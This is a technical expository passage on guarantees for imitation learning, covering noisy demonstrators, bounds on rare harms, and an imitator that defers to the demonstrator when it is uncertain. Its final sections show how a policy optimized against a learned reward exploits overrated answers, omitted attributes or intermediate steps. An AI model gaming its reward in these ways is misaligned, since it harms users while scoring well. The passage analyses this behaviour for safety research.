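The second term doesn't shrink with more data, and with T = 100 and b = 0.0001 it is 1, ignoring constants. The theorem requires exponential stability and policies whose action probabilities change gradually with the state. A deterministic demonstrator can't meet the gradual-change requirement exactly, but evenly spaced bins can meet a relaxed version that ignores differences of a few bin widths.

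Many systems use a learned set of representative actions instead of evenly spaced bins. A low rounding error on recorded data is not a sufficient test of such a set. The paper constructs a stable task in which a learned set has a tiny average rounding error on the demonstrator's data, yet the gap is of order T even with unlimited data. This can happen because a learned set may give two almost identical actions very different representatives, so a small change in state can cause a large change in action.

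Another method in the paper avoids the smoothness requirement. It learns a model of the environment, lets the policy act in the model from the real starting state, and carries out the resulting actions in the real environment. This reduces the rounding term from T²b to Tb, or from 1 to 0.01 in the example. The method requires that the candidate models include a correct one and that the system still be stable. A matching lower bound shows that no method that learns from rounded actions can remove the Tb term in general.

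### A demonstrator outside the candidate set

The log-loss bound also assumes that one of the candidate policies is the demonstrator's own. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) calls the error that remains when this is false irreducible, because neither a better algorithm nor more computation removes it. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, separate it from the error that data can remove:

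squared Hellinger distance of the trained policy ≤ factor × (squared Hellinger distance of the best candidate) + (a term that shrinks as n grows)

The first term stops shrinking. The factor in this term is at least 1 and depends on the training method. For log loss, the factor can be of order T even when every candidate policy gives reasonable probabilities to all actions.

Suppose the best refund policy is at a squared distance of 0.0001 from the clerk. The gap is at most R times the unsquared distance, so with R = 100 and a factor of 1, unlimited data would bring the bound down to 100 × 0.01 = 1. With a factor of 100, the bound would fall only to 100 × 0.1 = 10.

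Log loss can fail altogether when some candidates rule out actions. For example, one candidate copies the clerk perfectly except in one session in 1,000, where it gives the clerk's action zero probability. Another candidate tosses a coin at every decision. The 10,000 recorded sessions will almost certainly include at least one where the first candidate rules out the clerk's action. Its log loss is then infinite, so training chooses the coin-tosser.

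Rohatgi and colleagues smooth the loss to prevent this and combine it with a form of cross-validation. The factor is then of order T, apart from logarithms. Their method needs the demonstrator's probability for each action, so it can be used when the demonstrator is a language model but not when it is a clerk. They also prove that any objective that sums a separate loss for each step, including those of methods such as DAgger, has a factor of at least order T in the worst case.

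The recordings contain enough information to achieve a constant factor, but the known method for doing so needs too much computation to be practical. Rohatgi and colleagues show that, for a simple family of sequence models and under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can keep the factor from growing substantially with T. When each step has only two possible actions, an algorithm can divide the factor by any chosen constant by using more computation.

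These results don't invalidate a bound based on measured disagreement, because held-out runs already include the mistakes that no candidate can avoid. But more data may not improve the bound. A user can check this by training on increasing amounts of data. Suppose the share of held-out sessions with at least one disagreement is 9% after training on 2,500 sessions, 7% after 5,000 and 6% after 10,000. These figures fit a floor of 5% plus a part that halves whenever the data doubles. With R = 100, more recordings could lower the bound on the gap from 6 to about 5, but no further.

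If a larger model trained on the same sessions has a lower floor, the original candidate set was too small. If the floor doesn't change, the demonstrator may be acting partly at random or using information missing from the records.

### Information the learner cannot see

Suppose the fraud team phones the clerk about two claims per session. The clerk then approves or refuses each claim as the team advises, and half the advice is to refuse. The records show the claims and the decisions but not the calls, and nothing later in the session depends on them.

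The clerk's decisions on these claims look like coin tosses to the learner. An imitator that tosses a coin matches the recorded runs perfectly, so its total variation distance from the clerk is zero and the bound on the gap seems to be zero. But the imitator makes the wrong decision on one claim per session on average. If each wrong decision costs 1, the gap is 1.

The bound fails because the cost depends on the phone call, which is not part of the recorded run. If we include the call in the run, the clerk's policy depends on it but no candidate policy does, so the demonstrator is outside the candidate set. More recordings won't bring the best candidate any closer to the demonstrator.

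*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives an example in which a driver hears car horns but the learner has only visual data. The driver scores 1, and any policy using the given visual inputs scores 0.5. In the "Poisoned Doors" example from *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020), a teacher knows which door hides the reward and opens it immediately. A student without this knowledge learns to open each door as often as the teacher does, which amounts to guessing.

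A learner in this position needs to find out what it doesn't know, but a demonstrator who already has the information never shows how to get it. If the fraud team always phones the clerk first, the clerk has no reason to phone them. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) makes this point about exploration in general, though it uses "imitation gap" to mean the difference in what the learner and demonstrator can observe, rather than the difference in cost. Its remedy combines the demonstrations with a simulator and prior assumptions about the reward. The door paper's method mixes imitation with learning from reward. Both methods therefore need some information about the reward, which ordinary imitation doesn't need.

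Earlier events in a run can sometimes make up for part of the missing information. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* lets the policy use the whole history of the run to approximate the demonstrator's average action given that history. If a customer's earlier messages suggest fraud, that average moves toward refusal, but if the history contains no clue, the policy still lacks the information.

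The same paper also covers disturbances that neither the demonstrator nor the learner sees. In its example, airline staff set profit margins using their knowledge of seasons and events, but fluctuating operating costs change the actual prices. These costs affect the states in the data, so behavior cloning learns to predict the disturbance as if it were part of the staff's policy. The remedy assumes that the disturbance adds to the action and is independent of disturbances more than a certain number of steps earlier. The learner fits its policy so that its errors average to zero given only the history before that point. The method becomes weaker the longer the disturbance lasts, because this older history then provides less information about the current state.

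To find out whether information is missing, the user can ask the clerk to decide a sample of old cases again, using only the fields that the imitator receives. If the clerk reproduces the recorded decisions, the fields are probably sufficient. A clerk who acts partly at random will change some decisions anyway, so the clerk should also decide some old cases again with full information, for comparison. If the clerk changes many more decisions without full information, the simplest remedy is to record the missing information. If that isn't possible, the clerk should keep handling the cases that depend on it.

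A user who can draw a causal diagram of what influences what can also apply a formal test. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives a criterion that determines from the diagram whether imitation is possible. When the criterion fails, detailed knowledge of the demonstrator's recorded behavior can sometimes still make imitation possible. The result is only as reliable as the diagram, which depends partly on assumptions that the records can't confirm.

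### A changed environment

A disagreement rate applies to the environment where the demonstrator made the recordings. *Physical AI* warns that a robot's skill may fail when the task, the surroundings or the robot's body changes, and that several of these can change at once.

Suppose the refund policy gets every claim about a canceled subscription wrong and everything else right. Such claims made up 0.1% of the clerk's decisions last year, so the held-out disagreement rate is 0.001. The clerk always handles them correctly, and each mistake costs 1 with no later effects. This year, the company starts selling more subscriptions:

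| Share of subscription claims | Disagreement on last year's held-out records | Disagreement on new records by the clerk | Actual gap per session | T²ε ceiling from last year's records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 1% | 0.001 | 0.01 | 1 | 10 |
| 5% | 0.001 | 0.05 | 5 | 10 |
| 20% | 0.001 | 0.2 | 20 | 10 |

The held-out error stays the same in every row because the held-out records don't change. In the last row, the gap is twice the supposed upper bound.

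If no state has become more than W times as common at any step of the clerk's own work, the new disagreement rate is at most Wε and the gap is at most T²Wε. In the last row, W is 200. If the clerk now receives a kind of claim that never occurred in the old records, no finite W exists, and the old error rate does not limit the new one.

A few new sessions by the clerk would reveal a change of this size. If 1% of claims are subscription claims and they arrive independently, about 63% of sessions contain at least one, and the chance that five new sessions contain none is less than 1%.

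New demonstrations don't reveal every change, however. Suppose the flat verge from the earlier road example becomes a steep drop. The demonstrator's recordings and ε stay the same, but the gap over 100 steps rises from about 0.1 to 4.9. The T²ε bound of 10 still holds, but the tighter uTε bound fails if the user keeps the old recovery cost of 1. Anyone relying on the tighter bound has to measure the recovery cost again, preferably in a simulator of the new road.

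### Checklist

The last row of the table covers the requirement that an action have the same effect whoever chooses it.

| Assumption | Test | If the test fails |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement is possible | Check whether actions come from a finite set. If not, plot the cost of practice runs against held-out loss during training. | Use chunks, noisy demonstrations or evenly spaced bins. |
| The system is stable when left alone (for chunks and rounding) | In a simulator, replay the same actions from slightly different starting states and see whether the runs converge. | Add a low-level controller, or record noisy demonstrations. |
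| The demonstrator keeps the system stable (for noisy demonstrations) | Disturb the system slightly and see whether the demonstrator returns to its usual path. | Find a demonstrator who can recover, or keep the policy away from such states. |
| A candidate policy matches the demonstrator | Train on increasing amounts of data and see whether held-out error levels off. Repeat with a larger model. | Use a larger model, or query the demonstrator on the imitator's states. |
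| The learner sees what the demonstrator used | Have the demonstrator decide old cases again from the recorded fields alone. | Record the missing information, or leave those cases to the demonstrator. |
| Deployment matches the recordings | Compare the imitator's choices with new sessions by the demonstrator, and measure the recovery cost again. | Record new demonstrations and retrain. |
| The environment treats both alike | Tell customers that a machine is answering while the clerk does the work, and see whether the clerk's cost changes. | Use the clerk's cost under those conditions as the first term of the bound. |

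## Applying the bound to a demonstrator who errs and to rare severe harm

The guarantees so far compare the imitator with the demonstrator as they actually work, mistakes included. An employer may care more about how the demonstrator would do without mistakes. Suppose 1.5 of the clerk's expected cost of 2 per session comes from slips, such as typing the wrong account number, so the clerk would cost only 0.5 without them. An imitator with a gap of at most 1 costs at most 3 per session, which is 2.5 more than the clerk without slips. In general,

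imitator's cost = demonstrator's cost without slips + cost of the slips + imitation gap

More recordings can reduce only the last term.

We can apply the uTε bound to the clerk's slips by treating the real clerk as an imperfect imitator of a clerk who never slips. If a share η of the clerk's decisions are slips, and each adds at most u to the cost when no other slips follow, then together they add at most uTη. With u = 5, T = 100 and η = 0.003, this bound is 1.5. A colleague can estimate η by reviewing a random sample of decisions.

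If slips are random, the clerk's most frequent action in a given situation is usually the right one, so an imitator that always takes that action could do better than the clerk. Whether it can learn to do so from recordings depends on what a slip does to the rest of the run.

### How slips spoil recordings

Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, model slips as noise. At every decision, the demonstrator follows a clean policy with probability 1 − η and otherwise picks an action at random from a noise distribution ν. The probability of action a is therefore

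(1 − η) × (clean policy's probability of a) + η × ν(a)

The learner sees only the noisy actions but has to match the clean policy. Sriraman and colleagues first let it know η and ν, which makes its task easier. It can then use log loss to choose the candidate whose noisy version best fits the recordings. With enough recordings, that noisy version will be close to the noisy demonstrator, but the clean versions may be much further apart. If both clean policies are deterministic,

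squared Hellinger distance between the clean versions ≤ 2(1 + η) × (1 − η)^−(T+2) × squared Hellinger distance between the noisy versions

The number of recordings that the bound requires grows by the same factor, and the part with the exponent dominates it in long runs:

| Slips per decision (η) | (1 − η)^−(T+2) for T = 31 | (1 − η)^−(T+2) for T = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 1.4 | 2.8 |
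| 5% | 5.4 | 187 |
| 10% | 32 | 46,000 |
| 20% | 1,578 | 7.7 billion |

For a careful clerk, the factor hardly matters. It becomes a serious problem when the average run contains several slips.

Sriraman and colleagues show with an example that the exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case. A task has 31 decisions, and any slip in the first 30 leads to a dead end. Two candidate demonstrators agree on the first 30 decisions and differ only on the last. At η = 0.2, only about one recording in 800 reaches the last decision, so there is a 54% chance that none of 500 recordings includes it. Any learning method then has to guess what the demonstrator would do there. Since the learner copies the clean policy, it reaches the last decision in every run, and if it guessed wrong, it makes the wrong choice every time.

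The example depends on slips having lasting effects. If the clerk can carry on normally after a slip, the later decisions in the recording are still good evidence.

Noise can also make a demonstrator's rare choices harder to detect. If one clerk never closes a customer's account and another closes it with probability 0.001, the squared Hellinger distance between them is 0.001. Now suppose both clerks decide by coin toss in a fifth of cases. The squared distance falls to about 0.0000018, so telling the clerks apart takes roughly 560 times as much data. For demonstrators who act partly at random, the bound therefore includes another factor, which grows when the noise often produces actions that the policies would rarely take without it.

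### Asking a noisy demonstrator

If the learner asks the demonstrator what to do in the states the learner itself reaches, as in DAgger, the demonstrator still answers wrongly a fifth of the time when η = 0.2. But each wrong answer spoils only one label, whereas a mistake in a recorded demonstration can spoil the rest of the recording.

In the example, a learner that gets the first 30 decisions right reaches the last one in every practice run. If a slip there is equally likely to produce either of the two actions, each of the demonstrator's answers is right with probability 0.9, and the majority of five answers is right more than 99% of the time. It would take about 4,000 recorded runs to find five examples of the last decision.

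Sriraman and colleagues prove that the exponential factor disappears when the comparison uses the learner's own states. For deterministic policies, the squared distance between the clean versions is at most a constant times (1 + η)/(1 − η)² times the squared distance between the noisy answers. At η = 0.2, (1 + η)/(1 − η)² is about 1.9, regardless of the horizon.

They also give two algorithms for finding a policy that is close on its own states. NAIL (Noise-robust Aggregation for Imitation Learning) keeps a weight for each candidate policy. In each round, it runs a weighted mixture of the candidates, asks the noisy demonstrator about every state, and raises the weights of the candidates whose noisy versions best predicted the answers. NAILGUN is similar but always takes the mixture's most probable action. It requires a deterministic clean policy but doesn't require the values of η or ν.

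The table shows how many runs each guarantee requires to reach a squared distance of 0.01, with η = 0.2, a log term of 20, and noise spread evenly over seven actions. The figures omit constants.

| Method | T = 31 | T = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss on noisy recordings | 3.8 million | 18 trillion |
| NAIL | 300 million | 3.1 billion |
| NAILGUN | 3,400 | 3,400 |

At 31 steps, NAIL's guarantee is weaker than the one for recordings, even though NAIL's bound grows only with the square of the horizon. NAIL also covers noise of any known form and demonstrators who act partly at random, which makes its bound larger. For a deterministic demonstrator, NAILGUN has a much better guarantee.

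NAILGUN works only if the right action is the most common answer. If at most a share α of the answers are slips, and no single action accounts for more than a share ρ of the slips, then the right action has a probability of at least 1 − α and any wrong action has a probability of at most αρ. The right action is therefore the most common if α(1 + ρ) < 1, the theorem's condition. If every slip is the same wrong action, ρ is 1 and slips must make up less than half the answers.

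A clerk who wrongly believes that refunds over $500 need no receipt will make the same mistake every time. The mistake is the clerk's policy, so neither recordings nor queries will reveal a better one. The model also assumes that each answer has an independent chance of being wrong, which is doubtful when a person is asked nearly the same question five times.

### Experiments with noisy teachers

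On-policy distillation applies the same idea to language models. The imitator, called the student, writes a text. Training then moves the student's probabilities for each next token (a word or part of a word) toward those of the demonstrator, called the teacher. In the forward version of the loss, the student learns to predict tokens that the teacher would choose. In the reverse version, the student generates tokens and the teacher's probabilities are used to score them.

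The student usually samples its text from its own probabilities. Sriraman and colleagues compared this with a greedy student, which always picks its most probable token. They also call the greedy versions NAIL, although they trained them by ordinary gradient descent instead of by weighting candidates.

In the first task, a small transformer had to add 31 digits modulo 7 and write down the running total after each one. The teacher was a similar model with perfect accuracy, made noisy by replacing each total with a random digit with probability 0.2. After the first wrong total, all later ones were random. Only about 0.3% of recordings were free of errors. Both greedy versions reached perfect accuracy, but behavior cloning and both sampled versions had learned nothing after more than a million runs.

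The sampled versions probably failed because the student's random choices led to wrong totals, and after that this teacher's answers were useless. The forward version had the same problem with a clean teacher and stayed near chance, while cloning learned fastest.

This kind of noise is especially harmful to cloning, since one error makes the rest of a recording useless. In further tests with 3 to 31 digits and noise from 0 to 0.2, cloning worked well until errors had spoiled most of the recordings. A little noise sometimes improved cloning, perhaps because the recordings then covered more states.

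The second task was GSM-8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The teacher had 1 billion parameters and the student 270 million. Sampling at temperature 1, the clean teacher solved 59.89% of the test problems. At temperature 4, which makes the choice of tokens much more random, it solved none. The student solved 9.09% before training.

With the clean teacher, both forward versions of distillation brought the student to roughly 40%. The reverse versions ended slightly lower, and all four did much better than cloning. With the noisy teacher, cloning and both sampled versions scored zero. In their main text, Sriraman and colleagues credit only the greedy reverse version with progress, but they report in an appendix that both greedy versions passed 9.09%.

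A teacher sampled at a high temperature can solve no problems and still be informative, because raising the temperature flattens its probabilities without changing their order. Its random choices add up to nonsense over a whole solution, but if the student has written a sensible beginning, the teacher's most probable next token is the same as at temperature 1.

*Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (2026) raises doubts about whether students improve by imitating. It describes an experiment that sorted training runs by whether they contained noisy signals from the teacher. Students that trained only on the noisy runs improved about as fast as students that trained on all of them. If their improvement didn't come from matching the teacher, a bound based on closeness to the teacher doesn't explain it and may not apply to the result.

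It is also unclear which version of the loss is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* favors the forward version on the learner's own states, because earlier methods that use a reverse loss don't guarantee that each update improves the policy, even if the expert earns a higher reward. But in the noisy addition task, mixtures weighted toward the reverse loss learned slightly faster.

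### Bounding the probability of a rare harm

Suppose the clerk accidentally deletes the customer database in one session in a million. As with the misplaced address, a total variation distance of 0.01 would allow the imitator to do this in about one session in a hundred. In a company with 100,000 sessions a year, the clerk would delete the database about once in ten years, and the bound would allow the imitator to delete it about 1,000 times a year.

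Total variation distance is 0.01 whether a probability rises from 0.50 to 0.51 or from 0 to 0.01. Squared Hellinger distance is about 0.0001 in the first case and 0.01 in the second, so it is much more sensitive to new behavior. We can use this to get a tighter bound. Let p be the probability that the demonstrator causes the harm, q the probability that the imitator does, and D² the squared Hellinger distance between their distributions over runs.

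1. Take only the runs in which the harm occurs. Write the square roots of their probabilities under the demonstrator as one vector, and those under the imitator as another.
2. The squared length of a vector is the sum of its squared entries, so the two vectors have lengths √p and √q.
3. The squared distance between them is the sum of (√P − √Q)² over these runs. D² is the same sum over all runs, so the distance between the vectors is at most D.
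4. By the triangle inequality, √q is at most √p + D.

Squaring both sides gives

q ≤ (√p + D)²

With p = 10⁻⁶ and D² = 0.0001, this is (0.001 + 0.01)² = 0.000121, or about 12 deletions a year. A D² of 0.0001 guarantees a total variation distance of at most 0.01, so we can compare the two bounds for the same policy:

| Demonstrator's probability (p) | Limit on q from total variation | Limit on q from Hellinger |
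|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.106 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0121 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0101 | 0.0004 |
| 0.000001 | 0.010001 | 0.000121 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

For a deterministic demonstrator, the chance that the imitator ever disagrees with the demonstrator during a run is at most D², which gives the slightly better bound q ≤ p + D². The Hellinger bound is most useful for demonstrators who act partly at random.

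With a log term of 20, the finite-class bound of 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n requires 400,000 recorded sessions to reach D² = 0.0001. Sriraman and colleagues quote a version from Foster and colleagues with a larger constant, which would require 4.8 million. Keeping q to at most four times p would require a D² of 10⁻⁶, which means 40 million sessions even with the smaller constant.

If the company can recognize a harm, testing for it takes less work. If the imitator completes 25,000 practice sessions without deleting the database, q is below 0.00012 at 95% confidence. However, the test covers only the harm that someone looked for, and the result applies to real sessions only if the practice sessions resemble them.

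### Deferring to the demonstrator when uncertain

Even if the demonstrator never causes a harm, these bounds allow the imitator to cause it with a probability of up to D². To keep a very rare harm very rare, we need a bound that multiplies p instead of adding to it. Cohen and colleagues designed an imitator for this purpose:

1. Start with a list of models of the demonstrator and give each a prior weight. Update the weights by Bayes' rule whenever the demonstrator acts.
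2. Rank the models by weight. Keep each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
3. For each action, find the lowest probability that any kept model gives it. The imitator takes the action with that probability.
4. These lowest probabilities add up to 1 − θ. With the remaining probability θ, the demonstrator chooses the action.

For example, suppose two models remain. One gives "refund" a probability of 0.7 and "refuse" 0.3, and the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator refunds with probability 0.6, refuses with probability 0.3, and leaves the decision to the clerk with probability 0.1. Unlike in DAgger, the clerk's choice takes effect.

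As long as the true model is among those kept, the imitator's own probability of taking any action is at most the demonstrator's. Decisions handed to the clerk add at most θ times the demonstrator's probability, so each action's total probability is at most 1 + θ times what it would be if the demonstrator always acted. If the first model is the true one, refusals happen with probability 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.33, which is exactly 1.1 times the demonstrator's 0.3. According to *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), other agents also ask for help when uncertain, but this imitator is the only one proven to keep its own action probabilities at or below the demonstrator's with high probability.

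These factors multiply over a run. If θ is 0.01 at each of 100 steps, no run is more than 1.01^100 ≈ 2.7 times as likely under the imitator as under the demonstrator, so a harm with p = 10⁻⁶ has a probability of at most 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ under the imitator.

The difficulty is to show that θ stays small. Let w be the prior weight of the true model and |A| the number of actions. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model always stays among those kept with probability at least 1 − α/w. They also prove that the expected sum of θ³ over the imitator's whole lifetime is at most

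s = |A| × (24/w + 12) / α³

The imitator therefore asks less and less often as it learns. But s limits an average over all possible histories, and queries could be much more frequent in the few that contain the harm. Let q now be the probability that the harm occurs within T steps while the true model stays among those kept. The sum of θ³ can then average as much as s/q in those histories, and the proof leads to

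q ≤ p × exp[(T²s/q)^(1/3)]

Solving for q and writing x for T²s/(27p) gives their published theorem:

q ≤ T²s / [log x − 3 log log(1 + x^(1/3))]³

This limit on q approaches zero as p does, but extremely slowly. With two actions, s is at least 72, and even when s is 72, the theorem gives no information about a run of 100 steps unless p is below about 10⁻³⁹. It gives no information about the deleted database.

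The inequality for single steps is more useful in practice. The imitator computes θ before each decision, so the company can add up the values during a session and, before the total passes 1, give the clerk all remaining decisions. The product of the factors is then at most e, about 2.72, in every session, including those in which the harm occurs. The probability of the harm is therefore at most 2.72p + α/w, where the second term allows for the chance that the imitator discards the true model.

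Making α/w negligible requires a very small α, which keeps more models on the list and leads to more queries. Cohen and colleagues tried this in a simulation in which a travel agent chooses restaurants for three clients, who leave if the choices stop matching their tastes. They used about half a million models and set α to 10⁻¹⁴. If the models have equal prior weights, the chance of ever discarding the true one is at most about 5 in a billion. In 20 simulations of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help about 490 times on average, or in roughly 4% of the requests, and no client left. Here s is above 10⁵⁰, so the theorem's guarantee is far weaker than the simulated performance.

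The method allows for demonstrators who act partly at random, but it requires the true demonstrator to be among the models, and choosing α requires an estimate of w. Cohen and colleagues concede that the first condition is often unrealistic. They think it plausible that a close approximation would keep bad events rare, but they have not proved it. Comparing every model with a non-negligible weight is also impractical for neural networks. They cite experiments by Menda and others (2019) with a rough substitute, in which a small group of imitators is trained and control passes to the demonstrator when they disagree. This made the imitator more robust, but a mistake shared by the whole group will not prompt a query.

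The clerk must also be available at every step and decide as they would have if they had handled the whole session. A clerk who sees only the difficult moments may have missed something earlier or be out of practice. The p in the bound must then be the clerk's probability of causing the harm under those conditions, which may be higher than one in a million.

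## Comparing with a policy optimized against a learned reward

An imitator that stays close to its demonstrator can't be much better than the demonstrator. An employer who wants refunds handled better than any clerk handles them could instead collect people's judgments of many answers, fit a learned reward to those judgments, and train a policy to score as highly as possible on that reward. This policy may find good answers that no clerk would think of. But even a very small average error in the learned reward doesn't guarantee any useful limit on how badly the policy can do.

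### One bad answer in a thousand

Suppose a policy has to choose one of 1,000 answers. 999 of them are worth 1 each, and one is worth −100, perhaps because it gives a customer's bank details to a stranger. The learned reward scores the 999 good answers correctly but gives the harmful one a score of 2. The demonstrator picks an answer uniformly at random. The scoring error is 102 on the harmful answer and zero on the rest, so it averages about 0.10 over the demonstrator's answers.

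| Policy | Probability of the harmful answer | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 0.001 | 0.90 |
| Imitator at total variation distance 0.01, worst case | 0.011 | −0.11 |
| Optimizer | 1 | −100 |

Training makes a reward model accurate on average over its training data, but optimizing a policy against it favors the answers with the highest scores. An answer can score highest because it is good or because the reward model scores it too high. Here the reward model scores one answer in 1,000 too high, and the optimized policy gives that answer every time.

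You can't tell from the average error whether this will happen. If the harmful answer had a score of 0.5 instead of 2, the average error would still be 0.10, but the optimizer would always choose a good answer and do better than the demonstrator. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same constant to every score doesn't change which answer an optimizer chooses, because the ranking stays the same. A model that overrates every answer by 50 has an average error of 50, but this error does no harm.

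No answer is worth less than −100, so the optimizer's harm is limited by the range of true outcomes, not by the accuracy of the reward model. With a million possible answers, one of them harmful, the average error falls to 0.0001 and the optimizer still gets −100. We can construct a case like this for any average error above zero, so in this sense the optimizer has no limit on harm comparable to the imitator's.

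The imitation bound also depends on the range. The imitator can lose at most 101 × 0.01 = 1.01 relative to the demonstrator, but if the harmful answer were worth −10,000, the bound would be about 100. However, the imitation bound multiplies the range by a distance that more data can reduce, though only slowly when the demonstrator chooses at random.

More data also reduces the reward model's average error, but the optimizer may keep choosing the harmful answer until someone labels it. If people label 1,000 of the demonstrator's answers, there is a 37% chance that none of them is the harmful one. With a million possible answers instead, the chance is 99.9%. The imitator doesn't need labels showing which answers are harmful. If it repeats a randomly chosen answer from the demonstrator's records, it gives the harmful answer exactly as often as the demonstrator does, on average over the records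 the demonstrator might have produced.

### When the error is small everywhere

An optimizer is much safer if the reward model is accurate on every answer instead of only on average. Suppose no score differs from the true value by more than η.

1. The true value of the optimizer's answer is at least its score minus η.
2. Its score is at least as high as the score of the best answer, since the optimizer picks the highest score.
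3. The best answer's score is at least its true value minus η.

The optimizer's answer is therefore worth at most 2η less than the best answer. With η = 0.05, the optimizer in the example gets at least 0.90. This guarantee is better than any imitation bound because it compares the policy with the best answer instead of with the demonstrator. If the policy makes T decisions and the reward for each is off by at most η, the loss is at most 2Tη. In a refund session of 100 decisions, an error of at most 0.005 per decision limits the loss to 1.

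The difficulty is showing that the error is small everywhere. Suppose people check 30,000 random answers and find that the model scores all of them to within η. At 95% confidence, at most one answer in 10,000 has a larger error. That is excellent for most purposes, but an optimizer that draws 60,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest score could still draw six of the exceptions. Checking every answer is impossible, because a system that can choose from 50,000 words or parts of words at each position has about 10^470 possible texts of length 100.

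A user can also check the optimizer's own answers after training. In the example, a single check would expose the problem, because the optimizer always gives the same harmful answer. The user could correct that score and train again, but the optimizer would then search for the next overrated answer. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes the same point about rewards in general. Designers can usually fix a failure once they find it, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance. Checking also catches only harms that the checkers can recognize, whereas the imitation bound covers harms that nobody has thought of.

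### When the reward leaves something out

The 1,000-answer example assumes an error in the worst possible place. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows how optimization can lead to such a place by itself. In the paper's model, people want more of each of the world's several attributes. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. The reward covers only some of the attributes.

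Their example is a service that recommends content. The true value is the sum of four attributes the designer cares about: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose they start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and the reward counts only the first two. If the optimizer shifts resources evenly from the last two to the first two, the true value first rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5. It then falls to 14.1, with the first two at 7.07 and the others at zero. It falls no further because pushing an attribute below zero increases its square, which uses up resources instead of freeing them.

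Other constraints have no such stopping point. Suppose there are two attributes, a and b, the true value is a + b, and the constraint is e^a + e^b ≤ 2. Both start at zero, which is the best possible state. The reward counts only a, which can never exceed 0.693, but lowering b always makes room for slightly more of it:

| b | Largest possible a | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.490 | −0.51 |
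| −5 | 0.690 | −4.31 |
| −10 | 0.693 | −9.31 |

Between the last two rows, the optimizer lowers b by 5 units to raise a by 0.003. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under two conditions, optimization eventually pushes the true value below any chosen level. First, the achievable states above any given true value must form a closed and bounded set, so that moving far enough in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Second, an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

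The theorem is about rewards that completely ignore an attribute. If the reward in the two-attribute example gave b 1% of the weight of a, the optimizer would stop at b = −3.9, with a true value of −3.2. This is still bad, but the loss is now limited. The model also assumes that lowering any attribute frees resources for the others. If protecting customers' privacy used no resources, an optimizer that ignored privacy would gain nothing by reducing it. A reward fitted to human judgments is most likely to match the model where people can't see what they are losing, as with the slow decline of a community.

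An imitator keeps b roughly where the demonstrator leaves it, even if nobody mentions b. If neither attribute can fall below −10, the true value has a range of 20, so an imitator at distance 0.01 loses at most 0.2. If the attributes have no lower limit, the imitation bound does not limit the loss either.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the problem disappears if the optimizer holds the omitted attributes constant. They concede that this is hard when nobody has a list of those attributes. Their other remedy is for a person to keep revising the reward as the state changes, which works if the optimizer moves slowly enough and doesn't waste resources.

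### When the reward favors a step toward the goal

A reward model can include everything people care about and still overrate the steps that lead to those things. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is zero. At each step it can try to leave, and with a small probability ε it succeeds and reaches an intermediate state, where the reward is −1 per step. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, which gives a large reward M and sends the agent back to the common state.

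With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, a full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. Suppose the reward model gives the intermediate state a score of 5 instead of −1 and scores the other two correctly. The cycle then scores 1.03 per step, but staying in the intermediate state scores 5, so the optimizer stays there forever and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible average. A demonstrator who follows the cycle spends one step in 102 there, so the average scoring error on the demonstrator's steps is only 0.06.

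In the refund example, asking for a receipt inconveniences the customer but leads to a settled claim. If the reward model scores asking too highly, the optimized policy may keep asking and never settle the claim.

The paper also explains that this kind of error arises because people comparing two short clips of behavior consider where each one is heading, while the standard method of fitting a reward assumes that they judge only what happens within the clips. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons of single steps, the learned reward for a state equals the state's long-run value, up to a constant. In the example, the intermediate state would score 97.1 and the goal 99.0, with the common state at zero. An optimizer trained on these scores stays in the intermediate state whenever M is above about 1.01. More comparisons don't help, because they only give a more precise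 estimate of the wrong quantity.

These theorems about severe harm cover only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures where highly rewarding states are hard to revisit and unpleasant but promising ones are easy to stay in. They acknowledge that real reward models probably won't mix reward and long-run value exactly as their definition requires. The problem should also be smaller if people compare complete runs, since little is then left to anticipate.

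An imitator avoids this failure because the demonstrator's actions show when to move on. If it wrongly stays put on 1% of its steps in the intermediate state, its average reward falls by only about 0.0002 per step.

### Scoring outcomes and scoring actions

The 2026 paper makes a broader claim about capable agents. It distinguishes objectives that score outcomes from objectives that score actions directly, and gives imitation as an example of the second kind. For outcome scores, it asks how much information about people's preferences a fixed reward must contain before it is safe to optimize. Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a chosen safety threshold, which can be no higher than the value of a policy that knows nothing about the environment or people's preferences. The result has the form

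bits of information needed ≥ (1 / attainability) × (bits for the safety threshold)

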